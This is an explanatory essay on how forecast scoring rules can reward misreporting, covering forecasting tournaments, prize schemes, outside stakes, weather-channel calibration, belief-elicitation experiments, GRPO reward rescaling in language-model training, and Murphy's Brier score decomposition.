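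Relative scores also discourage forecasters from sharing evidence, because rivals can use it to catch up. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. These figures are only suggestive, because there was no comparable group without this incentive, but one top-ten forecaster reported having begun to comment less for this reason. Some people may also spread false evidence. In 2017 a little-known group called Delphi Analytica published a poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On PredictIt, a political betting market, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. The political scientist Michael McDonald, who looked into the case, thought money was probably a secondary motive.

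### Questions that can close early

Most platforms let people revise their forecasts while a question is open. GJ Open calculates a Brier score for each day, averages these over the days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing, and subtracts the crowd's median. It then multiplies the result by the participation rate, the share of possible days on which the forecaster was active. (GJ Open uses Brier's original scale, so its scores are double the ones given here.)

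Sempere and Lawsen prove that this procedure is improper for questions that close as soon as the event happens. In their example, a question is due to stay open for 52 weeks. The event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks, and if it hasn't happened by then, it never will. A forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and, if the question is still open, 0% from then on. The comparison with the crowd can be left out of the calculation because the forecaster can't affect the crowd's scores.

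If the event happens, the question closes after two weeks. The report r has then stood for the question's whole life, so the score is (1 − r)². If the event doesn't happen, r has stood for only two weeks out of 52, and the remaining weeks score a perfect zero. The average is then (2/52)r², and the forecaster's expected score is

0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52)r².

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecaster reports about 74%. That report has an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for the honest report of 10%. Exaggeration helps because the same two weeks count 26 times as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't, so the penalty for a forecast that turns out far too high is small.

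If a forecaster's belief is t and the early period makes up a fraction f of the question's full life, the best report is t/(t + (1 − t)f). Sempere and Lawsen write that someone who believes 1% might do best to report 99.86% when the early period is one day in two years. That figure is a mistake, since their own method gives 88%, but 88% is still far above 1%.

Sempere and Lawsen point to a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be Thailand's prime minister before 23 April 2021. The crowd's forecast began much higher than the passage of time alone would justify. A single question is weak evidence, and they doubt that anyone exaggerated deliberately. They think forecasters may instead have learned the habit from their scores. One user of a similar platform, CSET-Foretell, was more calculating, writing about a question on antitrust lawsuits that an early "yes" would earn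 a lot of points, and that by the time a "no" came in, years later, they probably wouldn't care about their score.

The flaw could also affect research findings. The Good Judgment Project improved its combined forecasts by "extremizing" them, or moving them towards 0% or 100%. Sempere and Lawsen consider an event with a 60% chance of happening in the first half of a question's life and no chance after that. Under the flawed procedure, a report of 75% has an expected score of 0.15, which is better than the 0.168 for an honest 60%. Under the ordinary Brier score, it would be worse, at 0.2625 against 0.24. Some of the measured benefit of extremizing might therefore have come from the scoring procedure, though Sempere and Lawsen guess that the effect was small.

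The solution is to fix the weight of each day in advance. If the first two weeks count for 2/52 of the score whether or not the event happens, the best report is 10% again. Metaculus does this by giving everyone a score of zero for the days between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. It calls this "score truncation", although Sempere and Lawsen use "truncate" for the opposite practice. The drawback is that someone who correctly foresaw an early event gets a small score for it, which puzzles users often enough that Metaculus has published an explanation.

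Good Judgment Inc, the company that runs GJ Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew of the problem. It had raised it during the original tournament, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored, but other participants voted against a correction. The company's in-house platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. GJ Open's public rules, last updated in August 2023 and still posted in December 2025, describe the same averaging and the same participation rate. The incentive to exaggerate therefore remains, unless "possible days" includes the days after a question closes early, which seems unlikely.

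### Prizes for finishing first

Suppose you and a rival both believe that rain has a 70% chance, the better score wins a prize, and a tie gives each of you an even chance of it. If you both report 70%, you tie. If you report 71% instead, you win whenever it rains, which raises your expected chance of the prize from 0.5 to 0.7. The exaggeration worsens your expected Brier score by only 0.0001, so it is worthwhile if you value the prize at more than 0.0005 on the same scale.

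Your rival can reason the same way and report 72%. Neither of you has a reason to stop until you both report 100%. You then each have an even chance of winning, and the organiser learns only that you both think rain is more likely than not.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else. It finds that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, so that even well-calibrated people appear overconfident. If a contest led Ben to report 90% and 10% instead of 70% and 30%, his record would look exactly like Carl's. An evaluator couldn't tell from the outcomes that Ben was misreporting and Carl was sincerely wrong. The paper adds that a decision-maker who adjusts appropriately for the exaggeration can still be well calibrated. That adjustment requires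 knowing roughly how much each forecaster wanted to win.

Some contestants openly optimise for rank. The data-science platform Kaggle runs an annual contest to forecast American college basketball games. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish. Witkowski and colleagues point out that this is bad for the organiser, because it distorts the reports and contestants spend effort predicting one another.

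A leader may hedge instead of exaggerating. Near the end of his department's 2010 football tournament, MacKay was ahead and submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead. They were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which the man in second place had been copying throughout. MacKay expects players just behind the leader to gamble. He recommends collecting all forecasts before the first match. This stops people from reacting to the standings, but it doesn't make honesty the best strategy, because a forecaster has an incentive to say 71% even when both forecasters report at the same time.

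Sempere and Lawsen simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions to see how much exaggeration helps. One group of skilled forecasters changed whichever of their forecasts was closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random, and its members reached the top five most often. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, even less often than the unskilled group. In a separate simulation of five questions with numerical answers and 30 rival entrants, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting them and 17.3% of the time when distorting two of them. The gain from distorting a single answer shrank considerably after about ten questions.

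### Why weaker forecasters win large tournaments

The best forecaster can lose a large tournament even when everyone reports honestly. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants. The true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points, with ten questions at each level. The entrants' typical errors were spread evenly between 0 and 30 percentage points. On each question, an entrant with an error of 10 points reported a probability that was 10 points too high or too low, at random. The entrant with the lowest total Brier score won.

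In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. An entrant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time, and one with an error of 20 points 92% of the time. But in the field of 300, the most accurate entrants never won, and the winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate.

Aldous explains this by comparing how much the scores vary. The best entrants all report nearly the same probabilities and get nearly the same score, so they have in effect one chance of winning between them. Weaker entrants make many different errors, and some of these happen to lean towards what occurred.

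In the simplest case, every event has a true probability of 50%, and a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and someone who says 30% or 70% has an expected score of 29, with a standard deviation of about 2. In a field of 300, a few people will finish about three standard deviations better than their expected score, so Aldous puts the likely winning score at around 23, which the perfect forecaster can't reach.

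The Brier score penalizes small errors so lightly that luck averages out only over many questions. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is wrong by 10 points on every such question has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400.

It is less certain how far the paradox applies to real tournaments. It is strongest when the best entrants' forecasts are very close to the true probabilities. When Aldous gave every entrant an error of at least 15 points, more accurate entrants did have better chances of winning, although the winners were still less concentrated among the most accurate than one might expect. He also assumed that entrants err independently, which he admits is unrealistic, since people who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. Research that Aldous quotes also found that superforecasters stayed highly accurate over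 hundreds of questions after their selection, which luck alone is unlikely to explain. His result is a good reason to distrust a single win in a 100-question tournament, but not a long record of high scores.

### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can make honesty strictly best only if it chooses the winner partly at random. If the reports and outcomes fully determined the winner, the contest would have a finite number of possible results, while each forecaster would have infinitely many possible reports, so honesty couldn't always be strictly better than every alternative.

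Their solution, called ELF, turns scores into chances of winning a single prize. It adapts a payment scheme from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, in which each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Forecasters can't change the others' scores, so the subtraction doesn't affect their best report. With two forecasters and the Brier score, each one's chance of the prize can be

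1/2 + (rival's Brier score − own Brier score)/2.

Your chance of winning and your rival's always add up to 1. If you both believe 70% and your rival reports 70%, reporting 71% now reduces your chance of winning from 50% to 49.995%. Dividing each person's score by the total of all the scores would be simpler, but it would again reward misreporting because that total differs between outcomes.

The drawback is that a much better forecaster wins only slightly more often. Dora's expected Brier score is 0.16 better than Ann's, which gives her a 58% chance of the prize. In larger fields, the same construction limits each forecaster's chance of winning to twice an equal share, so even a perfect forecaster in Aldous's field of 300 would have at most one chance in 150. Witkowski and colleagues show that, for two forecasters and one event and under some mild technical conditions, no other contest with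 strict incentives for honesty picks the more accurate forecaster more often.

I-ELF is designed for contests with many events. It holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 101 days, Dora would beat Ann about 95% of the time. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. But the lotteries add a lot of noise when forecasters are close in ability. Over 100 questions, MacKay's perfect forecaster has an 84% chance of beating a rival whose forecasts are off by 10 points, and would need about 10,000 lotteries to have the same chance under I-ELF. I-ELF also requires that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others, which is doubtful when, for example, several questions are about the same war.

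A lottery for the money doesn't remove the prestige of a high rank. Sempere and Lawsen note that forecasters who value prestige more than the prize will still exaggerate, and suggest keeping the winners anonymous. Organisers might then have to offer more money. They could also pay forecasters for the accuracy of their group as well as their own, so that forecasters gain by sharing evidence. Sempere and Lawsen give a formula for this, but it works only if the organiser pays the resulting amounts directly, so the total can't be fixed in advance. If forecasters compete for a fixed pool, the incentive to cooperate disappears.

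### How Metaculus divides its prize money

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero. Entrants with a positive sum receive a share of the prize pool proportional to the square of that sum, and those with a negative sum get nothing.

Sylvain, writing for Metaculus in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that the platform squares forecasters' totals before dividing the prize money because proportional shares would have spread it very thinly, and Metaculus wanted to reward its top forecasters. In past tournaments, squaring would have given an average of 21% of the pool to the winner and 73% to the top ten, compared with 41% and 61% under the previous system. Squaring also encourages people to start early, because someone who joins halfway through and earns half the total gets only a quarter of the prize.

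Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The qualification matters because a forecaster can gain by making their total more variable. The expected square of a total equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. With more independent questions, the square of the expected total grows faster than the variance, so the benefit of gambling becomes relatively small for a forecaster who expects to beat the others.

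Gambling remains attractive in a short tournament, or to someone who expects a total near zero, because a bad result pays no less than a mediocre one. To limit administrative costs, Metaculus no longer pays prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, and redistributes that money to higher scorers. This gives someone on course for a $40 prize an extra reason to take a chance on the last few questions.

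## Outside stakes, risk aversion and misunderstood rules

A forecaster with no rivals can also have reasons to misreport. Suppose an employer pays one forecaster according to their Brier score on every question. The forecaster may still have something else to gain from a particular report, dislike the risk in the payments, or misunderstand how the payments work.

### A bonus for high forecasts

Suppose a television station subtracts a forecaster's Brier score from their pay but adds a bonus of 0.2r, where r is the reported chance of rain, because high forecasts attract viewers. A forecaster with belief p then wants the expected Brier score minus the bonus to be as low as possible. This quantity is

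p(1 − p) + (r − p)² − 0.2r.

As r rises above p, the penalty (r − p)² grows at a rate of 2(r − p), while the bonus grows at a rate of 0.2. The forecaster gains by raising the report until the two rates are equal, at r = p + 0.1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 60% therefore reports 70%, losing 0.01 in expected score but gaining 0.02 in bonus. Anyone who believes it is 90% or more reports 100%, the maximum.

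With a bonus of br, the best report is p + b/2, so a smaller bonus reduces the exaggeration but does not eliminate it. A station that knows the size of the bonus can still recover the belief by subtracting b/2, here ten percentage points, from any report below 100%.

Suppose the station instead pays a fixed bonus of 0.04 for any report of at least 70%. A forecaster whose belief p is below 70% and who wants the bonus should report exactly 70%, since a higher report adds to the expected penalty and earns nothing more. This exaggeration raises the expected penalty by (0.7 − p)², which is less than 0.04 if p is above 0.5. Forecasters with beliefs between 50% and 70% therefore report 70%, and all others report their true beliefs.

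This distortion is harder to undo. A 70% report may come from someone who believes 51% or from someone who believes 70%, and no correction can separate them. If the station only wants to know whether the forecaster believes at least 70%, it can raise the bonus threshold to 90%, so that only people who believe at least 70% find the bonus worth claiming. The station would then sort the forecasters correctly but still not learn what each of them believed.

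### When the report decides what happens

A forecaster's outside stake more often comes from a decision that depends on the forecast than from an employer openly paying for high forecasts, which few would do. For example, an engineer who wants to work on a project has a reason to overstate its chance of success, even if the firm later scores the forecast.

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, trace the basic model to the computer scientist Craig Boutilier. In his model, an expert receives a proper score and also benefits from the decision that the report leads to. Boutilier asked how the decision-maker could add a payment that makes honesty optimal again. The television station, for example, could charge the forecaster 0.2r to cancel the bonus. To set the payment, the decision-maker must know the size of the stake, which the expert may prefer to hide.

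A forecaster may also have a stake in a group's combined forecast. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) models forecasters who each receive a proper score and also want the group's forecast to be higher or lower. Suppose ten people each earn a bonus of 0.2 times the average of their reports. Each person's own report r then adds only 0.02r to their bonus, so the best exaggeration falls from ten percentage points to one.

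Even a forecaster who cares only about the score may be dishonest if the report affects which action the decision-maker takes. The decision-maker can check a forecast only for the action taken, so forecasters have some control over which of their forecasts are scored. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that this undermines honesty in decision markets, where people forecast the results of several possible actions and the decision-maker uses those forecasts to choose one. Yiling Chen and colleagues found that forecasters still have reason to be honest if every action has some chance of being chosen, but this means the decision-maker must sometimes take an action that looks bad. Lovén and Tarkoma add that, whenever a decision-maker could separate good proposals from bad ones perfectly, the approval rule that is best for the decision-maker also makes truthful reporting suboptimal.

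In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who both recommends an action and forecasts its result. Suppose a firm can choose between a project with a 60% chance of success and one that is certain to fail. The firm follows the expert's recommendation and then applies the Brier score to the expert's forecast. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.24 for the first project and a perfect score of zero for the second. An expert who cares only about the score will therefore recommend the second project and correctly predict its failure.

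The firm can solve this by giving the expert a large enough stake in success. Suppose it pays the expert 1 if the project succeeds and subtracts the Brier score. The payment for success doesn't depend on the reported probability, so the expert still does best by reporting honestly. The expected payoff for a project with probability p becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the expert now recommends the project most likely to succeed. A smaller stake may not be enough. With a payment of 0.5, a project with a 40% chance of success has an expected payoff of 0.2 − 0.24 = −0.04, so the expert would still prefer a hopeless project, which has an expected payoff of 0.

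Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every rule that gives the expert the right incentives when making a recommendation amounts to giving or selling them shares in the decision-maker's project. If the decision-maker offers shares at steadily rising prices, the expert buys until the price reaches what they expect a share to be worth, which reveals their estimate of the project's value. If the project can only succeed or fail, this also reveals the probability they assign to success.

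With more than two possible results, the decision-maker learns less. For example, a new product might lose money, break even or make a large profit. The firm can give the expert a strict incentive to name the best product and its expected profit, but not to reveal the chance of a loss. Any extra reward for getting that chance right would make the expert favour products whose results are easy to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that a firm with several experts shouldn't let any of them bet against its project, because an expert who did so would gain if it went badly.

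### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Public rain forecasts seem likely to involve an outside stake. People probably complain more about getting wet after a dry forecast than about carrying an umbrella for nothing, so a broadcaster has a plausible reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 169,163 forecasts from the channel's website with rainfall records. The forecasts covered 42 places over 14 months from November 2004, at lead times from the same day to nine days ahead. At all but one of these lead times, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain on average. Next-day forecasts averaged 24.5%, while rain fell 21.2% of the time. The overstatement was greatest at low probabilities. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, its most common same-day forecast,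 rain followed only 5.5% of the time. Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated.

A bonus of 0.2r would not produce this pattern, because it would raise all but the highest forecasts by the same amount. A wish to avoid blame for unexpected rain on nearly dry days could produce it, but Bickel and Kim found a more mundane explanation in the channel's software, with help from Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer there. The channel's forecasters didn't adjust the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program made the smallest changes to the underlying figures that would fit the new description. The program counted anything up to 29% as dry, so it seems to have treated all probabilities below that level as nearly the same.

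The channel also avoided forecasts of 50%. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance of rain 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. People at the channel rarely changed forecasts more than six days ahead, so these came almost straight from the computer, and the gap probably wasn't due to a forecaster trying to seem decisive. The long-range forecasts also weren't based on good evidence. Nine days ahead, they ranged from 0% to 60%, but the frequency of rain across the different forecasts ranged only from 12% to 32%.

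Someone may have designed the software with viewers' complaints in mind, but Bickel and Kim present no evidence of this, and rainfall records alone couldn't establish it. Their study shows that an organisation's procedures can make its published probabilities differ from the best available ones without anyone intending to mislead.

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, followed up by analyzing almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, including the Weather Channel, for 2008 to 2010. Their regional tables show that when the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained 16% of the time in the West (*TWC West*) and 17% in the Southeast (*TWC Southeast*). These figures combine all lead times, so they don't show whether the channel had corrected its same-day forecasts.

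### Why cautious forecasters move towards 50%

So far, we have assumed that the forecaster wants the highest average payoff. Many people would accept a lower average in return for less risk, and under the Brier score they can reduce their risk by moving their reported probability towards 50%.

Suppose an employer pays £1 minus the Brier score in pounds. A forecaster who believes rain is 80% likely and says so receives 96p if it rains and 36p if it stays dry, for an average of 84p. Reporting 70% instead would bring 91p or 51p, which lowers the average by a penny to 83p and narrows the gap between the two payments from 60p to 40p. Reporting 50% would bring 75p either way and so remove the risk.

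A small increase in the report r raises the payment in proportion to 1 − r if it rains and lowers it in proportion to r if it stays dry. At the best report, the expected benefit of a further increase equals its expected cost. This gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (value of an extra penny if it rains)/(value of an extra penny if it stays dry).

For someone who only wants the highest average payment, an extra penny is always worth the same, so r equals p. A risk-averse person values an extra penny less when they already have more. If they report above 50%, they receive more when it rains, so the last fraction is below 1 and their report is lower than their belief. If they report below 50%, the fraction is above 1 and their report is higher than their belief. For example, if someone's satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, a belief of 80% leads to a report of about 74%.

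This assumes that people consider the payment on its own. Someone who thought of the £1 as a small addition to their savings would value an extra penny almost equally in either case, so they would have little reason to shade the report.

Experimenters had long noticed that people paid by the Brier score report probabilities too close to 50%. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) says that researchers came to see this as evidence of risk aversion. Theo Offerman and co-authors proposed a correction in 2009. The experimenter first asks each person about events with known probabilities, such as the roll of a die, and records how their reports differ from those probabilities. Someone who reports 74% when the chance is known to be 80% probably does the same with their own beliefs, so the experimenter reads their later reports of 74% as 80%.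 The experimenter doesn't need to know why the reports differ, but must assume that the person treats known chances and personal beliefs alike. The method also fails for someone who reports 50% whatever they believe.

Another solution is to give the forecaster a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a variable amount of money. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published this method, the binarized scoring rule, in 2013. The chance of winning equals 1 minus the Brier score. Because there is only one prize, even a risk-averse person should want the highest overall chance of winning it, which they get by reporting their belief.

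Paying in chances of a prize doesn't help if the forecaster values the prize differently depending on the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that money payments rely on two assumptions, that the forecaster is risk-neutral and that they value a payment equally whatever happens. The binarized rule removes only the first. For example, a stallholder who earns nothing on wet days might value the prize twice as much if it rains. By the formula above, if they believed the chance of rain was 50%, they would report about 67%.

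*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains why no scoring rule can solve this problem by itself. The stallholder ranks every possible payment scheme in the same order as someone who believes 67% and values the prize equally in any weather. So under any rule, the same reports are best for both of them. Because their beliefs differ, at least one of them has no strict incentive to report honestly.

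### What happens when people learn the rule

Danz and colleagues tested whether the binarized rule makes people honest in practice. They showed students at the University of Pittsburgh two urns, one red and one blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer would choose one of the urns at random, and the screen gave the chance that it would choose the red one, which was 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%. The students then reported how likely the red urn was, for a chance to win $8.

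The screen stated the chance, so the researchers knew what an honest student should report and counted any other answer as false. Each round also included two more guesses, made after the student saw balls drawn from the chosen urn, but these required some skill with probabilities.

All the students learned that the rule gave them the best chance of winning if they reported their most accurate guess. One group of 60 also received a description of how the rule worked. For every report they considered, the screen showed their chance of winning with each urn, and after each round they saw the chance they had earned. In this group, 41.5% of the reports were false, and 85% of the students made at least one false report. The average false report was off by almost 17 percentage points.

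When Danz and colleagues withheld the figures from another 60 students, the rate of false reports fell to 21.7%. These students still knew the size of the prize and were still told that honesty was best. They could ask for the details afterwards, but only one did.

| What students learned about the payments | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the stated chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
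| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Full details and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| Only that honesty was best | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| Feedback after each round: first two rounds | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| Feedback after each round: last two rounds | 34.2% | 40.6% |

The group with full details also tended to err towards 50%. When the stated chance was not 50%, 28.3% of their reports fell between the stated chance and 50%, or at 50% itself, compared with 5.8% in the group without figures. False reports towards the nearer extreme were not significantly more common in the group with full details than in the group without figures.

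A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report removed the tendency towards 50%. It also seemed to reduce false reports, though the reduction across all rounds could be due to chance. Danz and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the false reports in the group with full details came from difficulty combining the two chances of winning. They attribute another 38% to the task itself, because the group without figures also made such errors. They attribute the rest to other features of the incentives.

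For one thing, the incentives to be honest are weak. As with the £1 payment, reporting 70% instead of an honest 80% costs little, only 8 cents on average. It also raises the chance of winning with the blue urn from 36% to 51%, which some students seem to have found attractive. One student, who described themselves as risk-averse, wrote that they mostly reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. This is no safer, because the student still ends up with either $8 or nothing, and honest reporting gives a higher chance of the $8.

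Students whom a separate test identified as risk-averse were no more likely to report falsely or to lean towards 50%. This casts doubt on the older view that risk aversion explains the same tendency when forecasters are paid in money, since some of those forecasters may also have misunderstood the rule. In another test, Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and offered people only the pairs of chances that the rule generates. Most did not pick the pair with the best overall chance of winning, and their choices again leaned towards the middle.

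False reports can change what researchers conclude. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, in which men entered competitions more often than women, partly because they were more confident of winning. Men were again more confident among participants who didn't see how the rule rewarded each report, but the gap disappeared among those who did.

Withholding the details only partly solves the problem. About a fifth of the reports were still false, and the method depends on people trusting the assurance that honesty is best. It may also stop working as people gain experience. Students who were given no figures at first, but saw their chance of winning after each round, made more false reports as the session went on. The same could happen on a public platform, where forecasters can read the rules and see their scores for years.

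Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, re-examined the data from the original sessions, which checks the analysis but can't show whether other people would behave the same way. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, tested a different rule, the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In the usual version, a person reports a probability, and the computer then draws a number at random. If the number is higher than the report, the person gets a lottery with that chance of winning. Otherwise, they win if the event happens. Honesty is again the best policy because it always gives the person the bet they think is better. Sun also found more false reports when people learned how the incentives worked, and attributed them to misunderstanding. Participants spent the same amount of time on the task either way,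 so a difference in effort is an unlikely explanation.

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a later review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports. Researchers still have reason to pay for accuracy. In earlier studies cited in the 2022 paper, proper rules did better than improper ones, and improper ones did better than no payment.

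### Rescaled scores in machine training

A proper score can also lose its effect when a training program processes it before using it as a reward. Developers can train a language model to forecast by having it answer the same question several times. Once the outcome is known, the program scores each answer and adjusts the model to make the better-scoring ones more likely. Under a strictly proper score, this should lead the model towards the correct probability given its evidence.

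A popular training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) rescales the scores before the model learns from them. It subtracts the group's average from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how widely they vary. Subtracting the average does no harm, but the division changes which probability the model learns to report.

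Suppose rain has a 70% chance and the model gives two answers, 60% and 80%. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.22, so training should favour neither. The 80% answer is better than the group's average by 0.06 if it rains and worse by 0.14 if it stays dry. Weighted by probability, these differences cancel out, since 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.14. But the standard deviation of the two scores is also 0.06 if it rains and 0.14 if it stays dry. Dividing by it gives the 80% answer +1 for rain and −1 for a dry day, which averages +0.4. With two answers, the method in effect rewards the better score without regard to the margin, and the 80% answer scores better 70% of the time.

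In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this problem and measured its effects. They began with a toy model and 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of a "yes". The model had to learn a probability between 1% and 99% for each category and was rewarded by the logarithmic score. With rescaling, it learned to report 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below that. Its calibration error, the average gap between reported probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239 with rescaling and 0.002 without it.

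They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on a cell. The calibration error on new genes was 0.292 with rescaling and 0.036 without it. Two other training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation also gave well-calibrated forecasts.

Rescaling had almost no effect on how often the models gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. The toy model did so about 75% of the time with or without rescaling. For the gene predictions, the rate was 67% with rescaling and 68% without. A developer who checked only this kind of accuracy would miss the problem.

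The toy model learns the wrong probability because the rescaled reward is no longer a proper score. It has no belief apart from its report, so it isn't misreporting as a person might. Bereket and Leskovec trained with the logarithmic score, but they calculated that rescaling the Brier score would also favour overconfident answers.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. They show that, in large groups, training pushes the model towards a shifted set of probabilities. Each is the outcome's correct probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores the group would receive if that outcome occurred, rescaled so that the set adds up to 1.

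In the rain example, if the model's answers cluster around the correct 70%, their Brier scores vary 7/3 times as much on dry days as on wet ones, so rescaling shifts the target to about 84%. Once the answers reach 84%, the target is about 93%, and it keeps moving towards 100%. With more than two outcomes, rescaling can instead flatten a forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

Ye and colleagues tested this on AlphaBet, their system for training a language model to search news articles and forecast real events. They trained versions with and without rescaling, first using the Brier score as the reward and then the logarithmic score. With either reward, rescaling made the forecasts steadily worse on both scores but did not significantly change how often the model's favoured outcome occurred. Rescaling mainly harmed calibration, not resolution, and the forecasts became too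 extreme. All the runs started from the same language model, GLM-4.5-Air, so they don't show how large the effect would be in other models.

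## Splitting a score into calibration and resolution

Ann and Carl both have an expected Brier score of 0.25, Ann because she has no evidence about the day and Carl because he trusts his instrument too much. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula that separates these two faults by splitting the average Brier score into three terms. An evaluator can calculate all three from a record of reports and outcomes, without knowing how the forecaster arrived at the reports.

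### Deriving the formula

First sort the days by report, and let q be the frequency of rain on days with the report r. The average score on those days is q(1 − q) + (r − q)², so over all days

expected score = average of q(1 − q) + average of (r − q)²

where each report counts in proportion to how often the forecaster makes it. According to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, another meteorologist, Sanders, had got this far by 1963. The second average is the calibration term, which meteorologists call "reliability". It is zero if rain follows every report as often as the report says.

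Murphy's version divides the first average again. Let b be the base rate, which is also the average of q over all days. The average of q(1 − q) is then b minus the average of q². The average of (q − b)² is the average of q² minus b². These two quantities add up to b − b², or b(1 − b), so

average of q(1 − q) = b(1 − b) − average of (q − b)².

Substituting this into the first formula gives

expected score = b(1 − b) − average of (q − b)² + average of (r − q)²

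or, in words,

expected score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration term.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, reaches the same result by comparing three sets of forecasts for the same days: the issued forecasts, corrected forecasts in which the evaluator replaces each report with the frequency of rain on the days that report was given, and forecasts that give the base rate every day. The calibration term is how much worse the issued forecasts score than the corrected ones. Resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on the base rate, and uncertainty is the score of the base rate.

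### What would change each term

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. It is highest, at 0.25, when the base rate is 50%, and falls to 0.0475 in a place where it rains on one day in twenty. Raw scores from different places are therefore hard to compare. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate each patient's chance of having a disease. The first has the better average score, 0.13 against 0.23, but only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, compared with 45% of the second's. Giving every patient the base rate would have scored the same as the uncertainty, which is 0.09 for the first group and 0.2475 for the second. The first doctor did 0.04 worse than that, and the second did 0.0175 better.

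Resolution depends only on how the forecaster sorts the days, not on the probabilities used to label them. Yates gives the deliberately absurd example of an analyst who announces an even number of tenths before every day on which the Dow Jones average rises and an odd number before every other day. Suppose the analyst says 20% before each rise and 30% otherwise, and the market rises on half of all days. Resolution is then 0.25, the highest possible, because anyone who worked out the code could forecast the market perfectly. But the calibration term is 0.365, so the analyst scores worse than Ann.

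Resolution also depends on the benchmark. Murphy's formula uses the base rate, but Siegert argues that this is often too easy to beat, and that evaluators should use whatever simple forecast would otherwise be available. In his example, which applies the continuous ranked probability score to forecasts of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, resolution was 0.079 degrees when the benchmark was the long-run record, but 0.043 when it was a simple forecast based on the previous summer. Nearly half of the apparent information was therefore available to anyone who knew the previous summer's temperature. These figures are only illustrative, because they cover just 27 summers and the benchmark was fitted to the same data.

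The calibration term changes when the forecaster changes the labels. Zhu and Ebert explain that an evaluator can in principle always correct poor calibration statistically, but cannot improve resolution this way. They call the two attributes independent, which is true of relabelling, but new evidence usually changes both terms. If Ann bought Carl's instrument and trusted it as he does, her resolution and calibration terms would each rise by 0.04.

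A forecaster's ignorance can also increase the calibration term. Yates points out that most people have no idea how often borrowers default on personal loans. Suppose the true rate is 2% and someone forecasts a 20% chance of default for every loan. Their resolution is zero, but their calibration term is 0.18², or about 0.032, entirely because they don't know the base rate. An evaluator with the record could correct that forecast to 2%, but would be supplying a fact that the forecaster lacked.

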